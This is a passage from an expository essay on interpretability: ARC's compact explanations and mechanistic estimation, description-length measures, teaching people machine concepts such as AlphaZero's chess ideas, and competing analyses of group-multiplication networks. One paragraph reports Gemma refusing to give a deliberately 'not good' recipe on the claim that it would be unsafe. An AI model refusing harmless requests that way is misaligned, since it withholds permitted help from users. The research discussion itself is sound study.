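| The near-equality of the coefficients in two wedges | 22 bits |
| **Total** | **40 bits** |

The calculation explains almost everything about the accuracy, so the total is 40 bits. ARC judges, without having measured it, that this plausibly matches the selection that training applied, since training probably had to push the two pairs of coefficients together. The only firm limit is the size of the weights, which is 320 bits at 32 bits each.

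### Thirty-two weights, then 432

The next network ARC describes uses 32 weights to find the second largest of three numbers, and it is right 98.5% of the time. Even for a network this small, an explanation that checked every region separately would be too long to count as a good one. ARC's researchers shortened the work by using approximate symmetries in the weights, and their estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. They think they more or less understand this network, though they are less sure of that than they are for the ten-weight network.

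The researchers got stuck on a network that takes ten numbers and has 16 neurons and 432 weights. Parts of it are legible. One neuron holds roughly the largest number seen before the latest one, and another holds how much the latest number exceeds it. After the inputs 3, 1 and 7, they hold about 3 and 4. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. But it needs 22 neurons instead of 16, and most of the trained network's neurons have no counterpart in it. The researchers had relied on sparse connections in five of the 16 neurons, but most of the other 11 are more densely connected. They couldn't use what they knew to make an adequate estimate of the trained network's 95.3% accuracy, so they counted the explanation as incomplete.

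They published the network as a challenge. A solution has to estimate the network's accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as sampling, and it has to keep working when noise is added to the weights, so that one lucky guess doesn't count. Outside readers soon made progress in the usual way, by observing patterns in the network. One found a formula that accounts for 99% of the variation in four neurons, using the largest number so far, the second largest and the time since the largest appeared. Another, Keane, sorted the neurons by role and described a hidden state that moves along a spiral, where its angle represents the position. A commenter then asked Keane to turn this into an estimate of the accuracy, which would require deducing such patterns from the weights instead of observing them.

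Nobody seems to have met the challenge since. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk given on 31 August, Hilton (2026) still called the models uninterpreted.

ARC has made more progress on untrained networks. For a single ReLU neuron with standard normal inputs, the average activation is the length of its weight vector divided by √(2π), so it can be calculated without trying any inputs. With weights of 3 and 4, the length is 5 and the average is 1.99. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of calculation to whole networks with random weights. The method tracks summary statistics for each layer, such as the averages of the activations and how they vary together, and calculates how the next layer changes them. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling across a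 wide range of amounts of compute, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares this to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to keep the estimate good as training adds structure, which Hilton expects to be much more difficult. The base case isn't finished either, because the method gets worse as networks get deeper. ARC had also hoped that some mechanistic estimator would always beat sampling by at least a modest margin, but *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample. The matching sampling principle remains a conjecture, because it only requires the estimator to match sampling.

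### Short descriptions of features and weights

Other researchers apply the compactness standard to the description itself, using a principle from statistics called minimum description length. Under this principle, the best description of some data takes the fewest bits in total, counting both the description and the corrections for its errors.

Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey used this principle to judge sparse autoencoders in *Interpretability as Compression* (2024). Suppose a language model has 768 activations at each word, which take 6,144 bits at 8 bits each. If a sparse autoencoder has a list of 25,000 features and 65 of them are active, naming each active feature takes about 15 bits and giving its strength takes 8, or around 1,500 bits in all. Doubling the list adds one bit to every name, so for equally good reconstructions, the longer list shortens the description only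 if the number of active features drops to 62 or fewer, even before counting the bits needed to describe the list itself. This gives researchers a reason to stop splitting features into ever narrower ones, which the usual training goals don't provide. On images of handwritten digits, the best features by this measure were strokes, because whole digits made the list too long and tiny fragments meant that too many features were active at once.

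Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey also require that a person be able to understand each feature separately, a condition unrelated to the number of bits. Without it, a code could save more bits by making the meaning of one feature depend on the others. So even this version of the standard depends partly on what human readers can understand.

Parameter decomposition applies the same principle to weights. The method, which Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues proposed in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. The components should be simple, and the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input. In a network that doubles its first input and triples its second, one component would hold the 2 and another the 3. When the second input is zero, the network doesn't need the second component. Braun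 and colleagues recovered the right components in several toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. Neither method measures a network's accuracy, so a description can be short without helping anyone deduce what the network will get wrong.

### Zip files and lists of cases

A zip file of the weights does not give a compact proof, because a verifier would have to unpack it and then run every sequence, which makes the proof slightly longer than brute force. This is a good answer to the obvious objection that a zip file is compact and exact but explains nothing. The same reasoning applies to the program that trained the network, even though that program may be the shortest exact description of the network.

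ARC's standard is easier to cheat. An explanation of the 432-weight network could consist of the figure 95.3%, which is exact enough and takes only about 10 bits. ARC noticed this problem and now requires the explanation to help with many randomly chosen questions, such as how often the network is right when the first number is 1.3. With a million possible questions, a list of answers at 10 bits each would take 10 million bits. The explanation can't be much longer than the network's weights, which take fewer than 14,000 bits, so it has to contain something that many answers have in common instead of listing them all.

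Enumeration raises the opposite worry, because it checks every case exactly but explains nothing. Part of the answer is that enumeration is long. ARC admits that its analysis of the ten weights was close to brute force, since it took the wedges one at a time. That was acceptable for six wedges, but the number of wedges grows exponentially with depth, and the surprise would soon exceed the size of the weights.

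ARC's other answer is that sometimes a list of cases is all there is to know. For example, the output of a circuit with 100 input bits might depend on only the first 10, and happen to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. It is worth explaining why the other 90 bits don't matter, but there is no further reason for the 49%, so the estimator has to count the combinations, even if a reader finds that unsatisfying.

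A contest has shown that a method can score well without explaining anything. Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026), in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, invited programmers to estimate the average outputs of random networks within a fixed computing budget. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes an entry that runs the same 66,048 input points through every network and averages the results. The points come from an algebraic code that spreads them very evenly, and they were chosen without looking at any network's weights. The program scored about four times better than the sampling reference on the public test networks, but it only samples the outputs more effectively and doesn't explain why they have the average they do.

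The program was also written for networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons and returns zeros for any other shape. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) announced a switch to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, where the unmodified program would have been useless. Random networks have little structure to explain, so the contest isn't a fair test of ARC's hope that deduction will win on trained ones. But it shows that error against compute alone measures how good an estimate is, not whether anyone has an explanation.

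### Who chooses the language and finds the structure

A count of bits also depends on the language. The ten-weight example used one sensible language. In it, rescaling the neurons added no bits because the same step works for any network of that design, and asking for the sign of a weight added 1 bit. A language with other basic questions would give a different total, and the difference could easily be larger than 40 bits.

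ARC's conjecture rules out the worst abuse, a language with a single word for one particular list of weights. It requires one estimator for each network design, fixed before anyone knows the weights, so the explanation would have to define any such word, and the definition would count towards the explanation's length.

Finding the structure is a bigger problem. For the networks that find the largest of four numbers, people found it using concepts they already had before they wrote the verifiers. If that is always necessary, the compactness standard still needs a human reader at the start. ARC hopes to avoid this by building the explanation during training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the plan to detect each piece of structure as training adds it, turn it into advice for the estimator, estimate how likely the network is to fail catastrophically, and then train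 the network to lower that estimate.

In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, divides the plan into two bets. The first is that every surprising result of a computation has a good explanation. Christiano thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found one eventually. The second is that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it, which Christiano considers less likely than not. Christiano estimates the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

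So far, the 432-weight network counts against the second bet. Automatic training found its weights, and people who have worked hard on the network still can't explain it. But Christiano's bet is about an automatic search for explanations, and people have done most of the work on this network by hand.

### AI systems as readers

ARC expects that an explanation of a large network may be as big as the network and as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would read the explanation and, unlike a language model reading a label written in English, would need no concepts that people share. ARC describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not as "interpretability".

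A description that is compact for an algorithm may not be compact for a person. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), 1,250 participants tried to predict what various algorithms would do. The researchers expected people to succeed when an algorithm's objective was a familiar concept, formed a single idea in people's minds and matched the way people would apply it themselves. When all three conditions held, 61% of participants formed a mental model that closely or completely matched the objective, compared with fewer than 1% when any condition failed. An objective with a short formula can easily fail to meet these conditions. Many participants also predicted well with a partly or completely wrong model, so good predictions are weak evidence that a human reader has understood the mechanism.

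Defenders of intuitive explanations argue that people have to decide whether to trust a system. A defender of exactness can reply that people need a reliable answer to their question and don't need to follow how the network produces its outputs. Suppose a disaster requires three independent failures, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The chance of all three is one in 10¹⁸, which is too small to measure by sampling. A program that used this structure could calculate that number, and a regulator could act on it without examining the network's weights.

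The pneumonia model shows the limit of this reply, which is that an exact answer only helps people who already know which question to ask. A guarantee of the model's accuracy on past records could have been compact, exact and reassuring, but nobody could have learned from it that using the model to decide who needed care was dangerous.

There is also little evidence yet that AI systems can find or use such explanations for trained networks, although they can do the mathematics. An internal OpenAI model found and proved the counterexample to ARC's stronger conjecture.

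Mathematicians can check whether a proof is valid, but they have no equivalent test of whether an estimator works for the reasons its author gives. In the contest that AIcrowd ran with the Alignment Research Center (ARC), entrants could use language models as much as they liked. AI agents wrote most of skye_nygaard's program, and skye_nygaard calls the published account of how it works "a reading rather than a proof". ARC does not need the network to be readable, but it does want to understand the estimator. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC sets aside money for the method that most improves its own understanding, and expresses less interest in opaque code that a language model has optimised.

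## The view that readers should learn the machine's concepts

Some researchers want readers to learn the network's concepts. If a network relies on a concept that nobody has a word for, they want to invent a word and teach people to use it. By contrast, researchers who want intuitive explanations mostly keep to words that readers already know, and those who want exact explanations may not require that humans can understand them.

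In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people should learn the machine's concepts. They write M for the set of concepts a machine has and H for the set people have. Some concepts are in both sets and some are in only one. Their example of a concept only in M is whatever led the program AlphaGo to play move 37 in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move astonished expert players, and nobody has yet traced it to a general idea.

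A concept that people and machines seem to share may still differ in detail. Researchers at OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a new label, such as "sentiment" with a small M attached, as a reminder that the neuron probably doesn't match the human concept exactly. Interpreters always bring their own concepts to a network, and an unfamiliar label might make them less likely to see only what they expect.

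### When a new word is useful

A new word has to be at the right level of abstraction. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would almost never be useful, while "thing" applies to everything and conveys very little. Hewitt and colleagues see both problems in research on neural networks, where a complete account of every weight is too specific and a test that looks only at a network's outputs is too general.

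The concept must also be within the learner's reach. Hewitt and colleagues call this condition proximity and take it from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who described a zone between what learners can do alone and what they can do with help. Discrete logarithms are in that zone for someone who has just learned about remainders, but not for someone who can't yet multiply. The parts that interpretability researchers divide a network into may not meet this condition, because researchers find them with methods that don't factor in what people can learn.

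New words should also combine with old ones. Someone who knows "house" and "boat" can guess what a houseboat is. Similarly, a user who has learned a word for a model's concept of a good answer could ask for an answer that is good in that sense but short.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be enough to describe any machine concept, but argue that the description could be very long. If a concept takes 200 words to describe and comes up 50 times, repeating the description takes 10,000 words, whereas defining a new word and using it takes 250. Using the cosine to describe hundreds of neurons saves bits in the same way. But this argument shows only that existing words are inefficient, whereas the paper's title claims that they are inadequate.

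Another objection is that the gap between M and H will close by itself as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues expect it to widen, because a system that outperforms people must be doing something people don't know how to do. AlphaZero, a chess program that learned only by playing against itself, gives each side some support. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from its activations. A superhuman system can therefore share many concepts with people, but those concepts alone don't explain why it beats them.

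### Training a word while the model stays fixed

To teach a language model a new word, Hewitt and colleagues add a token to its vocabulary and give it an embedding, or list of numbers, copied from an unrelated word such as "single". They collect questions and add a request to each one, such as "Give me a ~ answer", where ~ stands for the new token. They pair each question with one response that shows the intended concept and another that is typical of the model. Training adjusts the new embedding until the model is more likely to give the first kind of response than the second. Every other number in the model stays the same, so a user who never types the new word gets the original model.

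Most of their early tests, on Google's Gemma, taught the model a human concept. In one, Gemma had to guess a whole number from 1 to 9. It usually chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses gave it about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen number. Choosing each number with equal probability would give a 69% chance after ten guesses. When the prompt included a new word for diversity, Gemma's guesses varied much more.

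In a test that went in the other direction, the researchers had Gemma score its own answers and trained a new word for "good" on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they used the new word to ask for an extremely good tiramisu recipe, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for a recipe that was extremely *not* good, Gemma refused, saying that it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. Refusals were often among the answers that Gemma scored lowest, whereas most people would think of a bad recipe as one that tastes awful. The new word had therefore captured something about Gemma's standards that the English word would miss. The effect on scores was modest, with averages of 3.8 out of 5 for "extremely good" answers and 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones.

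### Asking the model what the word means

In October 2025, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues published a fuller test, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They trained new words for seven simple concepts on a small Gemma model, with 2,100 examples for each concept. They also asked the model to define the words, although it had never seen their definitions. It described its "wrong" answers, for instance, as lacking "complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

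The model could have made up such definitions, so the researchers checked them with what they call plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the prompt with its definition and measured whether the model still behaved the same way. They tried single-word synonyms and longer descriptions, which another model wrote from Gemma's replies to twelve questions about the word.

The table shows how much of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training examples each version closed. For example, Gemma's answers averaged 787 words, and the training examples of short answers averaged 90. A score of 105% means the new word brought the average down to about 55 words.

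| Concept | New word | Longer description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| **Average** | **92%** | **83%** | **39%** |

The longer descriptions did nearly as well as the trained words, but a description can produce the right behaviour without giving a reader the right concept. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to be confused or unhelpful, reply with random words or characters, and make spelling mistakes. It closed 127% of the gap, which means it produced worse answers than the training examples did. Someone who read it would learn how to give bad answers of almost any kind. Plug-in evaluation compares only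 outputs, so it can't show that a description accurately reflects the steps inside the network.

The synonyms are even harder to interpret. The embedding for short answers started as a copy of "accurate", and the model's synonyms for the trained word included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". The embedding for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and its synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "single". These lists seem to partly reflect the starting word instead of the concept.

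Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for synonyms that work on a model for no reason people can see. In an informal experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", the average length of its replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. A reader who saw "lack" as a definition would probably misunderstand it, but anyone can quickly learn that these models treat it as a request to be brief. A concept can therefore be missing from everyone's vocabulary and still be easy to learn.

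Other research suggests that models can become better at describing themselves. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, in *Self-Interpretable Concept Representations*, report that asking a model to describe its own internal states is unreliable because the results depend heavily on the settings. They made it reliable by training a tiny add-on while leaving the model unchanged. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can learn to explain itself better than other models can learn to explain it.

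Almost all the concepts in the October paper came from people, though. The main exception was a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. That is much closer to a machine's concept than flattery is. When the researchers asked for such answers, the small Gemma model succeeded 67% of the time with the new word and 28% with five examples in the prompt instead. When they asked for answers that were also short and full of numbers, the combined score for all three goals was 0.48 with new words and 0.39 with examples. For short answers alone, the examples worked better. The study showed that one model could learn something about which answers another model rates as probable, but it didn't test whether a person could.

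### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The best test with people comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, guided by a neural network. The researchers assumed that it chooses one continuation over another because of some concept, and that this concept is a direction in the network's activations. To find this direction, they compared the activations along the continuation AlphaZero chose in each position with those along worse continuations it had considered. They then looked for a list of weights, with as few nonzero entries as possible, that gave the chosen continuation a higher score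 at every step.

Suppose a layer had only three activations. The chosen continuation gives (2, 1, 0) and then (3, 1, 1), while a rejected one gives (1, 1, 2) and then (1, 2, 1). The weights (1, 0, 0) give the chosen continuation scores of 2 and 3 and the rejected one scores of 1 and 1, so the first activation alone distinguishes them. The layer that the researchers mainly used has 16,384 activations. For some concepts the inequality is reversed and the chosen continuation scores lower, because a good plan can also consist of avoiding something.

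The search produced far too many candidates, including familiar ideas and some that applied to only one position. The researchers began with positions on which two versions of AlphaZero of different strengths disagreed, which favours ideas that it learned late in training. They then tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

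To check for novelty, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network. In the main layer, AlphaZero's positions varied in 8,269 independent directions and the grandmasters' in 7,857. They kept a concept only if they could always reconstruct it more accurately from the directions in AlphaZero's games than from the same number of directions in the grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

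The novelty test measures what people play, which isn't quite the same as what they know. A grandmaster might understand an idea but avoid it because it takes too long to calculate in a timed game.

The players thanked in the preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) are Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new ones. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase. They received no names or descriptions for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

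| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a small pawn move by Black, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakens Black's king so much that White can later give up the queen, the most valuable piece, and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

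Another concept involved taking control of space instead of winning back lost material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before being taught this concept, but missed the move in a new puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that human rules of thumb, such as bringing the king to safety as soon as possible, interfere. Grandmasters also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

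### What the four grandmasters learned

Altogether, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 51 afterwards. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, and the changes add up to 11 puzzles. Any whole-number changes that fit this pattern have a standard error of at least 0.3 across the 13 concepts, so the gain is less than three standard errors above zero. This is much weaker evidence, though the gain is still unlikely to be luck.

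A bigger problem is that the study had no comparison group of players. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange, slow moves, which would help with almost any puzzle taken from AlphaZero's games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with grandmasters, who look for unusual ideas all the time. Among their AI students, those trained on positions illustrating a concept improved more on that concept than those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Nobody has made the same comparison with people. A simple way would be to teach a grandmaster one concept and test them on another.

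Even if the grandmasters learned the concepts, it's hard to say what they learned. The researchers describe one concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", but warn that such labels oversimplify. They also tried to relate the new concepts to familiar ones, and found that the concept behind the queen sacrifice was linked to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links show what the concept is related to, but don't define it.

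A grandmaster who finds the right move can use AlphaZero's concept, but can't necessarily follow how the network computes it. The study is good preliminary evidence that experts can learn some machine concepts from examples, without new words, but much weaker evidence that they could follow a mechanism that uses those concepts. We also can't use it to estimate what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the researchers had already discarded nearly all the candidates.

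### Interpretability as teaching

*Position: Interpretability Is a Bidirectional Communication Problem* (Ayonrinde, 2025) argues that a good explanation must be faithful to the model, understandable to the interpreter and effectively communicated, and that current research concentrates on faithfulness and neglects the other two. The paper proposes two methods, pre-explanation learning and mechanistic Socratic explanation, that use a model's own representations to give interpreters new concepts.

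Pre-explanation learning teaches the reader concepts before the explanation starts. For the network that multiplies modulo 113, this might be a short course on discrete logarithms. Socratic teaching uses questions instead. A teacher could begin with the network and ask the reader to predict which inputs it would get wrong without one of its frequencies. The teacher would then use the reader's mistakes to choose the next concept to teach.

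A course is easier to plan and can serve many readers, but somebody has to know in advance which concepts they will need. That was possible for multiplication because number theorists had worked out discrete logarithms long before anyone trained the network. Letting readers ask questions suits concepts that nobody has described yet, though it takes more of the teacher's time. The grandmasters had neither a course nor a way to ask questions. They saw AlphaZero's calculations but couldn't try their own moves against it to find out why it had rejected them. Schut and colleagues suggest allowing this in future studies.

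The order in which readers learn concepts also matters. *Explanatory Machine Learning for Sequential Human Teaching* reports trials in which beginners learned merge sort, a standard method for putting lists in order. They understood more when the concepts came in order of increasing complexity. For some pairs of tasks, an explanation of the first also helped people understand the second. Someone may therefore fail to learn a machine's concept because they haven't yet learned an easier one.

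### Concepts that nobody has and concepts that nobody could have

Better teaching helps only with concepts that people can learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi divide the machine's concepts that people lack into those that people could learn with effort or a good explanation, and "alien concepts", which affect the network's behaviour but are fundamentally incomprehensible to people.

Treating all people as a single reader hides a further distinction, because most people lack concepts that specialists have.

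| Who lacks the concept | Example | What would show that people can learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Some readers | Discrete logarithms | Specialists already use it |
| Everyone so far | The idea behind AlphaGo's move 37 | One person learns it |
| Everyone, permanently | No confirmed example | Nothing could |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. Experts who study a network for months and find no pattern have shown only that they don't have the right concept yet. Nguyen's multiplication network once looked like noise, but nobody would now call its concepts alien.

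The principle of explanatory optimism is Ayonrinde and Jaburi's name for the hope that alien concepts are rare or unimportant. In its strong form, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of any intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class". In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi explicitly offer no arguments for either form, but present the principle as a conjecture and invite others to make it precise and then prove or refute it. They think interpretability researchers may need to work on something else if the weak form is false. If the principle is true, they think, people could learn whatever machines discover and wouldn't have to live in a world built on knowledge that no human has.

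The conjecture's most important term, "complexity class", still has no definition. The strong form would be trivially true if the class contained only systems that people can understand, and very hard to believe if it contained every possible computer program.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that "most" in the weak form could refer to the share of variation that people can explain. But an explanation could cover 99% of the variation in a network's outputs and leave out the rare inputs that make it do something dangerous. People who want interpretability for safety may need to understand those inputs more than the rest.

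### The case for optimism

Following the physicist David Deutsch, Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare their principle to the universality of computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would like a similar theory of explanation, in which some minds can understand any other mind in the same class. People might then be slower than an AI system but still able to understand anything it knows.

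People are universal computers, since someone with enough paper could carry out every multiplication in a network by hand. But that person, like the reader who has memorised all the weights, might understand none of the results. Being able to carry out any computation doesn't imply being able to understand any explanation, and nobody has yet given an argument that connects the two.

A better argument is based on aids to memory and thought. The strong principle assumes that people have plenty of time, good explanations and whatever tools they need. Good notation can make an idea understandable without any change in the reader's brain. Very few people can multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, but most schoolchildren can do it on paper. Matrix mechanics likewise became routine for physics students.

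These examples show that people have often learned concepts that once seemed beyond them. But they include only concepts that people did eventually learn. Concepts that nobody could learn wouldn't appear in any textbook, so the history of science would look encouraging even if alien concepts were common.

### The case against

One limit on how much of a network a reader can learn is time. People take in speech at roughly 40 bits a second, so someone who listened for 16 hours a day over 80 years would take in about 67 billion bits. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 16 trillion bits, which would take nearly 240 such lifetimes to hear. A person could therefore take in a complete account of the network only if that account were hundreds of times shorter than the weights. A large team could divide the work, but then no single member would understand the whole network.

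Memory is another limit, and writing things down helps mainly when people can work on one part of a problem at a time. In column addition, for example, someone who has finished a column needs to remember only the carry.

Teaching and new words both fail for a concept with no parts that mean anything on their own. Suppose a network detects a disease from 10,000 measurements, giving each one a small weight. The weights follow no pattern, and no smaller group of measurements is informative alone. A doctor could look up any weight and run the calculation on a computer, but a teacher would have nothing simpler to start with. The doctor could name the total, but the name wouldn't help much because it would only label a list of weights.

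Examples may still help, since people recognise faces without being able to say how, and the grandmasters also learned from examples. But this works only if people can perceive the pattern. Hewitt and colleagues point to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model go wrong. Changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a language model's response, and nobody knows how to reason about why. These cases plausibly involve alien concepts, though there may be a short explanation that nobody has found.

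### Evidence that would count

Successfully teaching people a machine's concept once is enough to show that the concept isn't alien. A convincing experiment would teach people the concept and test them on new cases, alongside a comparison group that studied random examples from the same machine for the same amount of time. To show that the learners understood the network's own concept and not just a useful substitute, the experimenters could strengthen or weaken that concept inside the network and ask the learners to predict what would change. Schut and colleagues have already done the first half of this test by strengthening known chess concepts in AlphaZero's activations, which led it to solve more puzzles on those themes.

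Testing the weak principle requires a different kind of study, because the principle is about most of what matters in a network. Researchers would have to choose concepts by how much they affect the network's behaviour, without excluding any that seem hard to teach, and then report how many of those concepts people could learn. If people learned nearly all of them in several very different networks, the weak principle would look much more plausible.

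A failure to learn a concept is harder to interpret than a success, because the teacher may be bad or the lessons may be in the wrong order. Repeated failures with different teachers and plenty of time would be evidence, but not proof, that the concept is alien. The evidence would be stronger if other AI systems learned the concept easily from the same lessons.

A proof would have to rule out every possible explanation, which is extremely difficult. Gregory Chaitin showed that for any fixed set of axioms, there is some number of bits such that no proof from those axioms can establish that a particular object's shortest description is longer than that. Counting only descriptions that a person could work through in a lifetime avoids this result in principle, but someone would then have to check an astronomical number of them.

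Many practical decisions don't depend on whether a machine's concepts are alien to humans. A concept that took a specialist 40 years to learn wouldn't be alien, but an explanation that relied on it would be useless to someone who has to decide this year whether to release a model.

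## When two expert readings of one network disagree

Nguyen's multiplication network looked like noise until someone who knew about discrete logarithms reordered a table. But knowing the right mathematics does not guarantee that a reader will see what a network does. In 2023 and 2024, two teams that both knew group theory well studied the same kind of small network and reported two different algorithms. At least one team had mistaken something it knew for something the network did, or had seen only part of the mechanism.

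The networks learn to combine shuffles of five objects, such as five cards in a row. There are 120 shuffles, and they form a group called S5. Given two shuffles x and y, the network has to output xy, the single shuffle with the same effect as doing y first and then x. There are 120 × 120 = 14,400 input pairs, and training uses 40% of them.

The design is simpler than a transformer. Each of 128 neurons looks up one number for x and another for y, adds them and applies a ReLU. For each candidate answer z, it then multiplies the result by a third number, looked up for z, and adds the product to z's logit. Each neuron is therefore defined by three lists of 120 numbers, and the dispute is about the pattern in those lists.

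### Multiplying matrices

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda described these networks in terms of irreps. S5 has seven irreps. The sign irrep assigns 1 to a shuffle made of an even number of swaps and −1 to one made of an odd number, and the standard irrep assigns each shuffle a 4 × 4 matrix.

They proposed that the network looks up the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y) and multiplies them to get ρ(xy). It then scores each candidate z by the trace of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹), where z⁻¹ undoes z and the trace is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is highest when z equals xy, because z⁻¹ then undoes xy and leaves a matrix that changes nothing.

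For the standard irrep, the trace of a shuffle is the number of cards it leaves in place, minus 1. A candidate's score is therefore the number of cards that it and the right answer send to the same place, minus 1. The right answer scores 4, a candidate one swap away scores 2, and a candidate that puts every card in the wrong place scores −1.

The evidence looked good. In the main network, the sign and the standard irrep accounted for more than 99.9% of the variation in the input lists, and their traces explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. When the researchers removed the standard irrep's ρ(xy) from the neurons' activations, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is higher than the 4.79 that would result from giving all 120 answers equal probability.

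But they worked out how the neurons multiply only for the sign. If s and t are the signs of the two inputs, four neurons are enough:

ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) − ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(t − s) = 2st.

They did not work out the corresponding step for the 4 × 4 matrices. The product ρ(xy) accounted for only 11.3% of the variation in the neurons that were supposed to compute it. The trigonometric account of modular addition had the same gap.

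Chughtai and colleagues also had a clue that suggested a different reading. When they plotted the input lists in two dimensions, the shuffles formed clusters that matched the cosets of a 12-element subgroup. The plotting method is partly random and the subgroup changed from run to run, so they couldn't say whether the clusters meant anything.

### Sorting shuffles into cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), Stander, Yu and colleagues trained 128 networks of the same design on S5 and another 100 on shuffles of six objects. They too noticed the irreps early on. Then they made a histogram of one neuron's input list and found that its 120 numbers took only a handful of values, one for each coset of a subgroup. They then checked every neuron against every subgroup (S5 has 156). In more than 99% of the neurons, the numbers varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than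 overall, and in most of these neurons they were almost exactly constant within each coset.

One example is a neuron that helps determine whether xy moves the card in place 5 to place 1. The first shuffle, y, moves that card to some place k. The second, x, moves the card in some place j to place 1. So the card from place 5 ends up in place 1 only if j and k are the same.

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
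|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number for x, if j is this place | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Number for y, if k is this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The 24 shuffles that leave the card in place 1 where it is form a subgroup, and the five columns for x are its cosets. The two numbers cancel when j = k. If j is 2 and k is 4, they add up to 4, so the neuron is active and the card can't have reached place 1. If j is 4 and k is 2, they add up to −4, which the ReLU turns into zero. The neuron is therefore inactive both when the numbers cancel and when their sum is negative, so the network needs a second neuron with the opposite signs to distinguish the two cases.

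An active neuron lowers the scores of candidates that move the card in place 5 to place 1, relative to all other candidates. There are 25 such pairs of starting and final places. Ruling out the false pairs leaves a single shuffle, much as approximate remainders narrow down the answer in modular addition.

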